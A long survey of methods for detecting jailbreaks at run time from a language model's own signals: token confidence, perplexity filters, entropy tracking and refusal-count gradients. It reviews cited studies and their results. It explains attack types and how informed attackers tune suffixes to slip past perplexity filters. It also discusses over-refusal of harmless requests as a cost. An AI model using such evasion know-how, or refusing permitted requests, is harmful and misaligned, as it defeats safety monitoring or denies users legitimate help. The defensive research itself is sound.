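# Test-time safety alignment: using a language model's own signals to detect and correct unsafe outputs

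## What counts as a signal from the model itself

Test-time safety alignment is a group of methods for catching and correcting a language model's harmful answers while the model runs, without retraining it. These methods address a failure in which the model refuses a harmful request but complies when the same request is reworded. For example, a chatbot may refuse to tell a user how to build a bomb, but give working instructions when the user asks for a scene in a novel where an old soldier teaches a recruit to build one.

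A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, and these vectors are the model's hidden states. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Generating an answer produces all of these quantities, but it does not produce gradients. A gradient measures how much a result, such as the probability of a refusal, would change if each of the numbers it depends on changed slightly. Those numbers can be the prompt's embeddings or the model's weights, which are the values set by training. A defender who has the weights can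 compute gradients for a single prompt.

The first refusal comes from safety fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights so that the model refuses or redirects harmful requests. A prompt that gets such a model to produce what it learned to refuse is a jailbreak. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) attributes the weakness to safety training using a finite set of examples, which cannot cover the effectively unlimited range of possible prompts. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses an older division of jailbreaks into two mechanisms, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. With competing objectives, the prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, as the novel scene does. With mismatched generalisation, the request takes a form that general training covered but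 safety training did not, such as a cipher or a language with little text online.

Jailbreaks also differ in how they look. Fluent jailbreaks are written in ordinary prose. In others, the attacker adds a machine-optimised suffix to the request, which is a string found by automated search and is usually unreadable. A signal that detects one kind can easily miss the other.

### The loop: read, compare, act

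In each method, a program computes a score from something the target model (the model being protected) produces, compares the score with a threshold, and then lets the answer pass, blocks it or corrects it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) writes the score of a prompt x as s(x) and the threshold as τ, and the detector flags the prompt when s(x) > τ. To keep false alarms to about 5% of harmless prompts, a defender scores a sample of them and sets τ so that 95% of the scores fall below it.

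Free Jailbreak Detection, by Chen and colleagues, is close to the simplest form of such a loop. It uses the probability of the answer's most likely first token as a rough measure of how confidently the model begins its answer. This confidence tended to be lower after a jailbreak than after a harmless prompt, so the detector flags a prompt when the confidence falls below a threshold.

Two adjustments widen the confidence gap between harmless prompts and jailbreaks. The first puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." in front of the prompt, which raises confidence more on harmless prompts. The second, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. This can change which of two prompts gets the higher confidence. For example, if the raw scores for three candidate tokens are 10, 9 and 1 on one prompt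 and 10, 8 and 8 on another, the top token has a probability of 73% on the first and 79% on the second. At a temperature of 2, these become 62% and 58%, so the first prompt now has the higher confidence.

High first-token confidence can indicate a harmless prompt on one model and a jailbreak on another, so a defender has to check the signal on the model in question. Chen and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the method ranks a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt; 0.5 is guessing. Against AutoDAN, an automated search that produces readable jailbreaks, first-token confidence without the two adjustments scored 0.89 on Llama-2-7B but 0.17 on Vicuna-7B. The 0.17 means that Vicuna's first-token confidence was usually higher on jailbreaks than on harmless prompts. With both adjustments, the scores rose to 0.96 on Llama and 0.80 on Vicuna.

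The defender separately chooses how to respond to a flag. The simplest action is to replace the answer with a stock refusal. A more ambitious option is to correct the answer, either by changing hidden states during generation to push it in a safer direction (steering) or by discarding the last stretch of text and having the model write it again.

### When the check can run

The loop can run at four points. It can run on the prompt, before the target begins its real answer, for instance by having the target write several trial answers and counting the refusals. It can run just before the first token, once the target has processed the whole prompt. The target's hidden states and first next-token distribution already exist by then, so using them takes almost no extra computation, which is why Chen and colleagues call their method free. The loop can also run during generation, at regular token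 intervals, or on the finished answer.

Researchers disagree about when to check. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) argues for detection before the response, because the system can then block a request before generating any unsafe text. Saglam and Kalogerias hold that a defender has to evaluate the response, since a harmful answer can be polite and contain no suspicious words. The novel scene partly supports them, because a model could write it well without including any usable detail, and the prompt doesn't determine which version will appear. However, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, that a check on the finished answer can't run until the answer is complete, so the user has to wait.

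### Own signals and outside signals

A signal is the model's own if the target model's computations produce it. Token probabilities, hidden states and gradients qualify, and so does text the target writes about itself, such as its judgment of whether its last answer was harmful. The outputs of a moderation service or a guard model (a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe) do not qualify.

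The usual taxonomies sort defences by where they act, not by whether the signal comes from the model itself. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes six stages, from training to a final guard on the output, and its input-guard stage groups perplexity filters, which measure how surprising a text is to a language model, with guard models. The terminology doesn't make the distinction either. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses "inference-time safety alignment" for a scheme in which an external defender analyses the request and either blocks it or puts a written risk report in front of it. The scheme leaves the target model's weights unchanged, but it doesn't read the model's internals. The method in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* also depends on an outside signal, despite its title. It adjusts the prompt's embeddings for up to ten rounds, stopping once OpenAI's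 Moderation API, which scores the answer in 13 categories of harm, gives a top score below 0.1.

The distinction affects how much computation a signal needs and what information it can contain. A guard model takes extra memory and time, while several of the target's own signals come from computation it already does. Others need more computation, since gradients require an extra backward pass and refusal counts require several answers. A guard model also receives only the text. If the request is in a cipher that the target can decode and a small guard model cannot, the target's hidden states may carry the meaning while the guard has no readable text to classify. The advantage of a guard model is its independence, because a disguise that works on the target may not work on a different model trained only to classify.

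The main objection to using a model's own signals is that a disguise that gets a harmful request past the model's refusal training may also distort its other signals. *HARC* (2026) offers a reason to expect otherwise, at least for hidden states. It compares two directions in hidden-state space, one associated with harmful content and the other with refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two diverge most in the late layers, and the paper finds similar structure across five model families. Where the directions are nearly orthogonal, a prompt can activate one without the other. The paper hypothesizes that certain successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, a detector can look for the harm signal even when the model has failed to refuse. The finding is less reassuring about the model's verdicts in words, which the same disguise may sway.

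Some methods are borderline because their verdicts depend partly on examples from outside the model. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property such as harmfulness from the target model's hidden states. Tehabsim and colleagues showed how much the examples can matter in a related detector, which compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half harmless and half malicious. With the original store, the detector caught 0.2% of one family of machine-optimised suffixes on Llama-3. They then replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts shaped like that attack, leaving the model unchanged. The detector now caught all of that family, but its average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. It seems fair to count probes and their relatives as the model's own signals, provided one remembers that somebody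 chose the examples. Other signals need no trained classifier. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), for example, tracks how uncertain the model's predictions are from token to token and from layer to layer.

Papers classify perplexity inconsistently. Saglam and Kalogerias list it among the signals that come directly from the target model. *SelfGrader* (2026) groups a well-known perplexity filter with methods that use hidden representations. Tehabsim and colleagues treat perplexity as a surface feature of the text, and Chen and colleagues describe filters that compute it with an auxiliary model. Perplexity is the target model's own signal when it is computed from that model's probabilities, but an outside measurement of how unusual the text is when another model supplies them. The difference may matter little for unreadable suffixes, since almost any language model assigns gibberish a low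 probability.

A system can also use external signals for some steps of the loop and the target model's own signals for others. In *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an external guard model detects the unsafe text, and the target model then writes a criticism of its own output to guide the new attempt.

### What access each signal needs

The signals a defender can use depend on how much access the defender has to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) borrows three terms from software testing: black-box access (send inputs, see outputs), grey-box access (some view of the inner workings) and white-box access (everything, including weights and gradients). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) develops this scheme for outside evaluators, and it also applies to defenders.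 Each row of the table adds to the signals in the rows above it.

| Access | Signals it adds | Usual term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | How often the target refuses over repeated tries; its verdict, in words, on a prompt or an answer | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | Confidence in the first token; perplexity of the tokens covered; the probability of "yes" against "no" in a self-check | Grey-box |
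| Hidden states | Probe scores; changes from layer to layer; steering as a way to correct | Grey-box to read them, white-box to change them freely |
| Gradients | How strongly the prompt's embeddings or the model's weights bear on a refusal or a compliant answer | White-box |

Developers can get the signals in every row of the table for their own models, and so can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. Companies that build products on someone else's model through an API, an interface for sending requests over the internet, have less access and cannot count on even the second row. The API feature described in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) returned the log probability of each output token and of up to five likely alternatives. A customer could use these to measure first-token confidence but not to compute the prompt's perplexity, because the feature did not return log probabilities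 for the prompt.

Newer models have often given less access to log probabilities. In 2025, Microsoft listed them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Anthropic documented that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignored the setting that requests them. A user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* on OpenAI's developer forum could get them only with reasoning switched off. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user on Google's forum reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return them, although the older 2.5 Flash had.

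Providers have a reason to be careful, because outsiders can use log probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note. One possible compromise is de facto white-box access, the 2024 paper on audits' term for letting outsiders run any computation on a model without being able to copy its weights. A customer could then, in principle, run a probe on hidden states that never leave the provider's servers.

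### Four measures

A detector's detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer from the whole system. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets it through *and* the model then produces harmful text. Suppose the detector flags and blocks 70 of 100 jailbreak prompts, and the model refuses 20 of the remaining 30 and gives harmful answers to the other 10. The detection rate is 70% and the attack success rate is 10%, not 30%.

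The attack success rate also depends on the judge that labels answers as harmful, which is usually another model. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 answers that an automated judge from the HarmBench test suite had labeled harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore interpret their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not as a measure of harm prevented.

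Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and it overlaps only partly with false positives. A safety-trained model can refuse a harmless question, such as how to kill a process on a computer, even when no detector is running. A false positive also does not always lead to a refusal. If the system responds by having the model rewrite its answer, the user may still get a useful reply after a short delay.

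## Filtering prompts by perplexity

A perplexity filter flags prompts that a language model predicts badly. It targets suffixes optimised by automated search, because the search chooses each token for its effect on the target model, whether or not the tokens make sense together.

### The formula and the two filters

For a prompt x of t tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

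where the sum runs over all t tokens and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to token i after processing the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: a token with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of about 3 nats, and a token with a probability of 1 in 3,000 has about 8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens.

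A whole-prompt filter runs the prompt through the model once, averages the surprisals and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. A sliding-window filter averages over short stretches, such as 10 tokens, and uses the highest average as the score. Some versions cut the prompt into consecutive blocks instead of overlapping windows, which saves a little arithmetic.

Suppose a prompt has 40 ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 3 nats each, followed by a suffix of 20 tokens at 8 nats each. The total surprisal is 280 nats, or 4.67 per token, so the whole-prompt perplexity is about 106, compared with about 20 without the suffix. A 10-token window inside the suffix averages 8 nats per token and has a perplexity of about 2,981, so the suffix stands out far more clearly than in the whole-prompt perplexity.

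The gap widens as the prompt gets longer, because ordinary text lowers the whole-prompt average. With 400 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the whole-prompt perplexity falls to about 25, while the window's perplexity stays at 2,981. But the window method also flags a harmless prompt if it contains one odd stretch of text, such as a long web address.

### Early tests on optimised suffixes

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) tested both filters on five open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. Each model scored the prompts with its own probabilities, making this an early test of self-perplexity. The attacks were 20-token suffixes generated by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search method published the same year.

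Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. None of those requests could therefore trigger the filter, so the model's safety fine-tuning still had to refuse them. The filter only had to detect strange text added to a request. With a window of 10 tokens, the windowed filter caught every suffix on all five models. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of suffixes on one model and none on the others.

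The cost appeared on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of these harmless prompts that each filter flagged.

| Scoring model | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues considered dropping roughly one in ten legitimate requests untenable. They suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence instead, such as having a second model paraphrase them. With paraphrasing, a legitimate prompt flagged by mistake would be reworded instead of refused. Paraphrasing cut the suffixes' success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for those requests with no suffix.

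Jain and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter and searched for suffixes that were both effective and low in perplexity. Such suffixes were hard to find. When the search put as much weight on low perplexity as it could while remaining useful, nearly all of its suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. A better variant of the search got 32% past the windowed filter. They attributed the attackers' difficulty to the weakness of existing methods for optimising text, and warned that better ones might appear.

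Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested several attacks on ten open models behind a windowed filter that passed 99.9% of ordinary text. Attacks that used unreadable suffixes and ignored the filter almost always failed. When attackers took the filter into account, the strongest attack succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 89% without a filter. On Llama-2-7B, its success rate fell further, from 82% to 63%. A stricter threshold that passed 95% of ordinary text reduced that to about 25%. Strict filtering can therefore hinder even informed attackers, but many services would not accept a 5% false positive rate.

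In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored every prompt using probabilities from GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, regardless of which model the attack targeted. Their data consisted of 1,407 attacks generated by GCG, 79 human-written jailbreaks for GPT-4, and about 175,000 harmless prompts, including chat messages, reading-comprehension questions, science problems and requests about code.

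Nearly 90% of the machine-made attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but so did many harmless prompts, some with perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. Alon and Kamfonas measured performance with F2, which combines the detection rate and precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks), giving more weight to the detection rate. The best single perplexity threshold, near 1,000, reached an F2 of 87.2%. A small classifier that used both perplexity and the number of tokens reached 94.2%. Length helps because the harmless prompts with extreme perplexities were mostly very short, while an attack consists of a full request plus a long suffix.

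The 94.2% score depends heavily on the mix of attacks. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 real suffix attacks in the test set and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Because the human-written ones made up only 6% of the attacks, missing them all lowered the score by about five points. The same classifier would look nearly useless on traffic where most jailbreaks are fluent. The length feature may also suit these attacks better than others, because every search started from a suffix of the same length.

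### Why harmless prompts score high

Perplexity measures how unusual a text is, and a lot of harmless text is unusual. Short prompts also tend to score high because perplexity is based on the average surprisal per token. The first token has no context, so its surprisal is nearly always high, and a short prompt has few other tokens to offset it. If the first token has a surprisal of 9 nats and the next two have 5 each, the perplexity is about 563. If the same first token starts a 60-token prompt whose other tokens have 3 nats each, the perplexity is about 22. Alon and Kamfonas got no perplexity value for some one-word messages, including "Hi", "ok" and "continue". Such messages are easy to predict within a conversation, so scoring them together with the earlier turns should remove part of the problem.

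Code and mathematics also score high, but because they contain names and symbols that the surrounding text does not determine. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an account of Google DeepMind's tests, also lists web addresses among the likely causes of false alarms. A stronger scoring model can learn a programming language's grammar, but no model can predict the random characters in a document link or a password.

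How a perplexity filter handles other languages depends largely on the scoring model's training text and on how the model divides words into tokens. Boreiko and colleagues used a very simple scoring model, a table of how often each pair of tokens occurs in a largely English collection of a trillion tokens. They translated 300 English requests into twelve languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of the originals, 29% of the German translations, 38% of the French, 60% of the Hungarian and 69% of the Finnish. Finnish and Hungarian build long words by adding many endings, which produces token pairs that are rare in English.

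Yet the filter rejected none of the Korean or Chinese versions, so distance from English does not fully explain the rejections. The tokeniser probably splits those scripts into small pieces that recur constantly. If so, the filter might also miss a strange suffix in Korean. A filter that rarely rejects harmless prompts on average can still block most of what a Finnish speaker types, and a false positive rate measured on English prompts would not show this.

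### Marking the suspicious span

A single perplexity score for a prompt does not show which part is unusual. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that labels each token as normal or adversarial. Harmless tokens, such as those in an unusual surname, can also have high surprisal, so the method does not use surprisal alone. It also relies on adversarial suffix tokens appearing consecutively.

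It compares two explanations for each token. Either the token comes from ordinary language, with the probability p₀,ᵢ that the scoring model gives it, or it comes from an attack, which the method treats as a random draw in which every printable token has the same probability p₁,ᵢ. The label cᵢ is 0 for normal and 1 for adversarial. The program chooses the labels that minimise

Σ −[(1 − cᵢ) log p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ log p₁,ᵢ] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

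The first sum is the total surprisal under the chosen explanations. The second adds a penalty λ each time the label changes from one token to the next, which discourages isolated labels. The third adds μ for every adversarial label, so a negative μ makes the method more likely to label tokens as adversarial.

Suppose λ is 20, μ is 0, and every token has a surprisal of 10 nats under the random-draw explanation. Labelling a rare surname of 14 nats in the middle of a sentence as adversarial would save 4 nats but add a penalty of 40 for the two label changes around it, so it stays normal. Labelling a 20-token suffix averaging 12 nats at the end of the prompt as adversarial saves 40 nats and adds a penalty of only 20 for a single change, so the whole suffix is labelled adversarial. This includes any common word inside it, because the penalty for switching to normal and back would exceed the saving.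 The 8-nat suffix from the earlier example would be missed unless the defender lowered μ below −3.

An algorithm finds the best labels in time proportional to the length of the prompt. Hu and colleagues also built a version that gives each token a probability of belonging to an attack, and a program can display these probabilities as a heatmap over the text. The first token often looked adversarial, so they made both explanations equally likely for it.

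On 107 prompts with GCG suffixes and 107 without, both versions separated the two groups perfectly. With GPT-2 as the scoring model and default settings, about 98% of suffix tokens were labeled adversarial, and about 89% of the tokens labeled adversarial belonged to a suffix. Perfect separation was easier to achieve because the harmless prompts were short, clean English requests, with none of the code, mathematics or foreign text that causes most false alarms.

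Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) ran a harder test in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. They collected 1,012 suffix attacks from five search methods, several of which aim for readable text, and chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the readable attacks. On six open models, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than guessing. The matching made that result inevitable, but it also shows that the whole-prompt average is of little use once attackers write fluently.

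Alshaalan and Rodrigues's own detector uses entropy, which is the expected surprisal of the next token under the model's predictions. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible. They found that entropy in ordinary user messages stays close to its level in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation. An optimised suffix often raises entropy and keeps it raised.

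The detector measures the normal level and spread of entropy on the system prompt, then converts each later token's entropy into a deviation Zₜ from that level. It keeps a running total, Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ), and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. In ordinary text, the deviations largely cancel and the total keeps returning to zero. If the deviations in a suffix average 1.5, the total rises by 15 in ten tokens. The last point where the total was zero is an estimate of where the suffix began.

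This detector achieved an F1 between 0.77 and 0.85 across the six models, against 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed perplexity filter. F1 weighs precision and detection rate equally. Since half of the prompts were attacks, flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67, so neither method comes close to solving the problem. The new detector was much better at locating the attack. On Llama-2-7B, 80% of the prompts it flagged triggered it only within the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed filters with various window lengths.

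The advantage comes mainly from keeping a running total. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same procedure to plain surprisal on Llama-2-7B, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.87. A defender who already computes perplexity could therefore improve the filter considerably by accumulating surprisal along the prompt instead of averaging it in fixed windows. The defender would also not have to choose a window length, on which the evidence conflicts. In this study, the best length ranged from 1 to 15 tokens depending on the model, and 20 did consistently worse, whereas Google DeepMind found that 20 worked best for emails.

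### The target's perplexity or a reference model's

Unreadable suffixes can be detected about equally well with probabilities from the target model or from a separate reference model. Hu and colleagues tried eight scoring models, from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Llama 2 with 13 billion. All eight perfectly separated prompts with these suffixes from prompts without them. Larger models located the suffix more precisely. The overlap between the marked span and the true one was about 95% for the smallest GPT-2 and above 99% for every Llama 2 model.

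This suggests that perplexity uses very little information specific to the target model. The target's hidden states may encode that a request is harmful, but its perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and a small unrelated model can estimate that nearly as well. The reasons for using the target's own probabilities are therefore mostly practical.

A defender who runs the target model can get its surprisals with almost no extra computation, whereas a reference model adds a component, though a small one. The smallest GPT-2 needs less than a gigabyte of memory and runs on an ordinary processor, and the pair-counting table of Boreiko and colleagues only requires lookups. A reference model can also reject a prompt before the target processes it. It may be the only option for a company that rents a model through an API, since APIs often don't return probabilities for the prompt.

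A capable target model should raise fewer false alarms than GPT-2 when used to score prompts. A recent model trained on code and dozens of languages should assign a much lower perplexity to a Finnish question or a Python function than GPT-2 does. The evidence for this is indirect, and Jain and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, because the false alarm rate on the same harmless prompts ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on which model scored them. A threshold based on the target also needs recalibrating whenever the developer updates the model, whereas one based on a fixed reference model does not.

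The sharpest disagreement concerns informed attackers. On Llama-2-7B, Boreiko and colleagues found that their strongest attack succeeded 62% of the time against both the pair-counting filter and filters based on the target's own perplexity, compared with 90% when there was no filter. The attacker needed about four and a half times as much computation against the self-perplexity filters as against the pair-counting filter. Boreiko and colleagues consider this a false sense of security, because the attack takes more computation to find but the model is no more robust. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, argue that in general a defence which greatly increases the attacker's computation is valuable in itself.

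Jain and colleagues' argument is valid in principle, but the amounts of computation here are too small to support it. The more compute-intensive attack needed about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a single modern data-centre chip can perform in minutes. A defender who runs the model should probably still use its own probabilities, because they require no extra computation and are likely to cause fewer false alarms, but not because they are harder to evade.

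### What the filter still contributes

By 2025 it was clear that perplexity filters catch only one kind of attack. Wang and colleagues describe them as an early type of input check that works only against GCG-style attacks with unreadable suffixes. The filters can miss fluent jailbreaks entirely. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because a well-written role-play is as predictable as any other story.

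Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on a commercial model, Gemini 2.0, against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or calendar entry that the model later retrieves. The filter scored only the retrieved text. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless items, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the three attack methods produced ordinary sentences, which the filter was unlikely to catch.

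The filter did well against the third method, which appended random-looking tokens. It caught 75% of these attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false positives, and 68% on Gemini 1.5 Pro with a false positive rate of 1%. With a window of 20 tokens, detection reached about 90% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. These false positive rates are far lower than those of Jain and colleagues, probably because the harmless items were all emails. A threshold can be fitted more closely to one kind of text than to the variety that users paste into a general chatbot.

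Training may be making the filter less necessary. After Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful injections, the random-token attack's success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 99% on Gemini 2.0 to zero, while the strongest natural-language attack's rate fell only from 100% to 95%. Among open models, Boreiko and colleagues found that suffixes that worked on Llama-3.1-8B used more common token pairs than those that worked on Llama-2-7B, even when the attacker wasn't trying to evade the filter. They suspect that Meta had trained the newer model to resist gibberish. Where developers have trained models this way, a perplexity filter mostly catches attacks that would have failed anyway.

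Perplexity filtering remains useful as an extra layer that takes little compute, especially for older or lightly trained models and for narrow channels such as retrieved documents. Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends a perplexity check for production systems. Another proposed use is to save money by running guard models less often. Alshaalan and Rodrigues put their entropy detector in front of Meta's Llama Guard and called the guard only for prompts that looked statistically odd. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them suffix attacks, this avoided 34% to 42% of the guard calls, depending on the guard's version, without lowering F1. The best windowed perplexity filters avoided 14% to 18%.

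That arrangement has a serious weakness against fluent jailbreaks. Their statistics are ordinary, so the gate would let them through without calling the guard model, which might have recognised the harmful request. This test could not reveal the weakness because every attack in the stream was an optimised suffix. A safer design sends high-scoring prompts to further checks but never uses a low score to exempt a prompt from the checks it would otherwise get. This gives up the reduction in guard calls, but the other checks still run on fluent jailbreaks that the filter misses.

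## Using refusal rates and gradients as warning signs

A fluent jailbreak reads like ordinary text, but the model often responds to it less consistently than to an ordinary request. Each token is chosen partly at random, so a model that complies with a jailbreak on one try may refuse it on the next. A small change to the prompt may also cause a refusal. The model does not refuse a harmless question, such as one about train times, on repeated tries or after small changes to the prompt.

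Two methods from 2024 use this difference as a warning sign. They measure how the model tends to respond to a prompt rather than how surprising the prompt's wording is. Gradient Cuff counts refusals and estimates how easily the count changes. GradSafe generates no answers and instead examines how the model's weights would have to change for the model to agree.

### Counting refusals

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from p(x), the probability that the target model refuses prompt x, and call 1 − p(x) the refusal loss. It is high when the model tends to comply. Nobody can read p(x) off the model directly, so the detector samples N answers and computes

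f(x) = 1 − (1/N) · Σ Yᵢ

where Yᵢ is 1 if answer i is a refusal and 0 if it is not. So f(x) is simply the share of answers that are not refusals. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a short list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

The first step rejects the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5. With N = 10, six refusals give f(x) = 0.4, so the detector rejects the prompt. Three refusals give f(x) = 0.7, so the prompt goes on to the second step.

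This majority vote mostly rejects prompts that the model would probably have refused anyway. Hu and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B and on Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on 70,000 shared chatbot conversations. Vicuna refused 23% of jailbreaks with no defence and 30% with the majority vote alone.

### Measuring how easily refusals return

The second step nudges the prompt's embeddings and measures how sharply f(x) changes. The change tends to be larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. A plausible reason is that a jailbreak works only within a narrow range of inputs, so a small move in almost any direction makes the model refuse again, whereas a similar move from a harmless prompt doesn't cause refusals.

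An exact gradient is unavailable here, because sampling a token and matching a phrase are all-or-nothing operations without a slope. Gradient Cuff therefore uses zeroth-order gradient estimation, which needs only the function's values at several nearby points:

g(x) = (1/P) · Σ [ (f(E + μuᵢ) − f(E)) / μ ] · uᵢ

Here E is the prompt's embeddings, one row of numbers per token. Each uᵢ is a random direction and μ is a small step size. The program adds μuᵢ to every row, samples N new answers, and divides the change in f by μ to get the slope in that direction. It multiplies uᵢ by this slope and averages the results over P directions. The detector rejects the prompt if the norm (length) of g(x) exceeds a threshold. (Hu and colleagues print a sum without the factor 1/P, but the norms they report fit an average.) Saglam and Kalogerias use the same kind of estimate to adjust embeddings.

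The main experiments used N = P = 10 and μ = 0.02. For the prompt with three refusals, f is 0.7. If the first nudge produces eight refusals, f falls to 0.2 and the slope is −0.5/0.02 = −25. If the other nine nudges have effects of the same size, the norm is about 500. If each nudge changes only one answer in ten, the norm is about 100. The thresholds for Vicuna (about 131) and Llama-2 (about 429) both lie between these norms, so the detector would reject the prompt in the first case and accept it in the second. Hu and colleagues chose the thresholds on harmless prompts so that the two steps together would reject at most 5% of them.

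Some of the measured slope can be due to chance. If the model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, the refusal rates in two batches of ten answers typically differ by about 0.2. The formula turns that difference into a norm of about 200, which is above Vicuna's threshold. By this arithmetic, the second step on Vicuna would reject most such prompts even if the nudges had no effect.

A simpler detector that rejected any prompt with two or three refusals might catch many of the same attacks with only ten answers. Hu and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it would, because they kept the cut-off at half when they removed the second step. The nudges clearly have an effect on machine-optimised suffixes, though. The median gradient norm for GCG suffixes on Vicuna was 876, which corresponds to the nudges changing nearly nine answers in ten.

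The full procedure needs N(P + 1) answers, or 110 with these settings: ten for the original prompt and ten for each of its ten nudged versions. A prompt that fails the first step needs only ten, but harmless prompts rarely fail it, so ordinary users nearly always wait for all 110. Raising the total from 10 to 40 answers improved average detection by 13.7 percentage points when the extra answers came from new nudged versions, but by only 2.6 when they were added to existing versions.

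### Results by type of attack

Hu and colleagues made their jailbreaks from 100 AdvBench requests and took 100 harmless test prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The table shows the share of prompts that either the detector or the model refused.

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG suffixes | 98.8% | 89.2% |
| AutoDAN (readable prompts) | 84.2% | 49.2% |
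| PAIR (an attacker model rewrites the request repeatedly) | 77.0% | 69.4% |
| TAP (a branching version of PAIR) | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Base64 (the request in a standard text encoding) | 80.2% | 100% |
| Translation into German, French, Swedish or Chinese | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Average of the six attacks | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Harmless prompts | 2.2% | 3.4% |

On Vicuna, the mean attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 25.7%. Nearly all of that drop came from the second step, which raised the refusal rate from 30% to 74%. On Llama-2, which has stronger safety training, the same step raised the refusal rate from 70% to 88%.

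These success rates also rely on the phrase list, so every answer without a refusal phrase counts as a successful attack. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the defense reduced Vicuna's rate from 46% to 13%. This is about the same proportional improvement, but many of the answers originally counted as successes were evidently not harmful.

The comparison with perplexity supports using refusal rates and gradients as warning signs. A filter using Vicuna's own perplexity stopped every GCG suffix but only 1.4% of the AutoDAN prompts, while Gradient Cuff stopped 49% of those prompts. Gradient Cuff compares less favourably with a guard model. Vicuna with Llama Guard 2 refused 83% of the AutoDAN prompts and 77% of all attacks, at a false positive rate of 4%, without the 110 answers that Gradient Cuff needs.

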